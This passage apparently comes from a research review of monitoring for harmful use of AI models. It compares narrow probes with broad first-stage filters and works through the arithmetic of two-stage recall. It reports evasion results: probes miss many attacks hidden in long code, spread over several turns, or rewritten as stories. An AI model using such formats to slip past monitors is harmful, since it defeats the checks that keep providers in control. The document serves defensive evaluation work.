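Anthropic trained its probe on probabilities that a larger classifier assigned to whole conversations, although the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate guard models did. These false alarms matter less than they would for a probe working alone, because a flag only sends the conversation to a second classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations, and the full system flagged roughly one in 110 of those. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one serious weakness. All the target questions concerned the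 four kinds of weapon, so these tests don't show whether the system detects other harms.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained to detect cyber misuse can miss it when the format changes, even if the definition of misuse stays the same. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in large amounts of computer code. A simple linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, compared with 14% of the short ones. The probe they selected, which scores text by its most suspicious stretch, missed only 3% of the hidden attacks. But it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

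Alfano and colleagues, at Reflection AI, leave ambiguous passages out of both training and scoring, so the 93.1% figure doesn't cover the passages where a monitor is most likely to make mistakes. Their probe also did worse on the harmful requests in a separate cybersecurity test, catching 78.7% of them, and it flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. It flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, so the false-positive rate also depends on the source.

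### Narrow monitors and broad first filters

The main argument for a narrow monitor is that its examples can be better. Cybersecurity experts can write a usable policy for hacking and collect harmless requests that resemble attacks. Doing the same for "harm" is difficult because every subject has its own harmless look-alikes. A narrow class also lets a provider set a threshold that suits the danger. Alfano and colleagues expect that extending their method to other harms, such as biological weapons, will require suitable data, clear policies and separate tests for each.

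A narrow monitor isn't trained to flag harms outside its class, and its designer may even have labelled other harms 0, as happened with the probable bomb request in the earlier chemical-weapons example. Providers can add a monitor for each new harm, but the harm has no monitor until someone notices it and collects examples.

A broad first filter is meant to cover this gap. It sends anything suspicious to a slower and more careful check, so it can afford many more false alarms than a monitor that blocks requests by itself. If the monitors' scores follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.91 gives these figures:

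| Share of harmless requests sent on | Share of harmful requests sent on |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33% |
| 5.5% | 62% |
| 10% | 73% |

Sending on 10% instead of 1% more than doubles the recall, at the price of ten times as many checks. The filter still passes 27% of the harmful requests, and the second check never sees those. For the combination,

overall recall = share of harmful requests sent on × share of those that the second check catches

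If the second check catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, the two checks together catch about 66% of all harmful requests at the 10% setting. A narrow probe with better recall on its own harm would be a better first filter for it, so a provider might run both.

There is good evidence that two-stage monitoring works, but it comes from narrow filters. Kramár and colleagues used their cyber probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic's first stage is also narrow. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI uses a somewhat broader first stage, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology at all. A more compute-intensive system then looks for danger. Because the topic filter doesn't have to separate harmful biological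 requests from harmless ones, it can send the second stage a new biological threat that nobody has labelled, but it will miss new threats in other subjects.

The second check must also be broad. If the high-stakes probe sends a stalking request to a classifier trained only on cyber attacks, the classifier will probably let it through. A language model prompted with a general question is a better choice, and Martin and Roger's results suggest that training it on one kind of harm can improve its judgement of others. The sticking failures are a reason to test such a model first on questions far from its training task.
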